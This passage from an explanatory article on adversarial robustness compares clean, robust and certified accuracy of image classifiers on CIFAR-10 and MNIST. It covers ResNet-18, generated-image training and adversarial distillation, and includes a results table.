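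On ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, the method raised clean accuracy from 82.92% to 83.69% and robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 47.94%, averaged over three training runs. On the larger WideResNet-28-10, clean accuracy was practically unchanged and robust accuracy rose by 0.8 points. The method makes real progress on both measures for ResNet-18, but most of the accuracy cost remains. Bunzel's reference for an ordinary ResNet-18 is 93.02%, so the cost falls only from about 10.1 points to 9.3.

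Training on generated images has a much larger effect at this size too. Wang and colleagues' best version, on a close relative of ResNet-18, has 82.76% clean accuracy and 51.65% robust accuracy. A network of the same design on RobustBench, trained with 100 million generated images, has 87.35% clean accuracy and 58.50% robust accuracy.

### MNIST is still easier to defend

The best CIFAR-10 networks have closed much of the gap with MNIST in accuracy under attack, but not in certified accuracy, which counts only the images where robustness can be proven. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) used the same seven-layer design on both datasets. They trained a "teacher" network adversarially, then trained a "student" to match the teacher's outputs while keeping its own outputs within limits that a program can verify.

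| Network and measure | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher, clean accuracy | 99.43% | 73.55% |
| Teacher, robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | 93.83% | 41.99% |
| Student, clean accuracy | 98.85% | 53.69% |
| Student, robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | 94.64% | 36.69% |
| Student, certified accuracy | 93.98% | 35.84% |

Training the network so that its robustness can be proved lowers clean accuracy by 0.6 points on MNIST and almost 20 on CIFAR-10. The extra training is necessary because the verification program could not prove the MNIST teacher robust on any of the first ten test digits within 1,000 seconds, even though the teacher withstood AutoAttack on nearly 94% of the test digits.

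SortNet, a different design whose outputs cannot change by more than its inputs do, does somewhat better on CIFAR-10, with 40.39% certified accuracy and 54.84% clean accuracy. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes networks with this kind of limit as the clear leaders at this budget. Certified accuracy is still more than 53 points higher on MNIST, even though the budget there is larger.

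Under AutoAttack, the difference has shrunk by more than half, from 44 points between the networks of Mądry and colleagues to about 20 points between the MNIST student and Wu and colleagues' transformer. But the MNIST student has only seven layers and was trained on the original digits, while the transformer is far larger and needed 50 million generated images.
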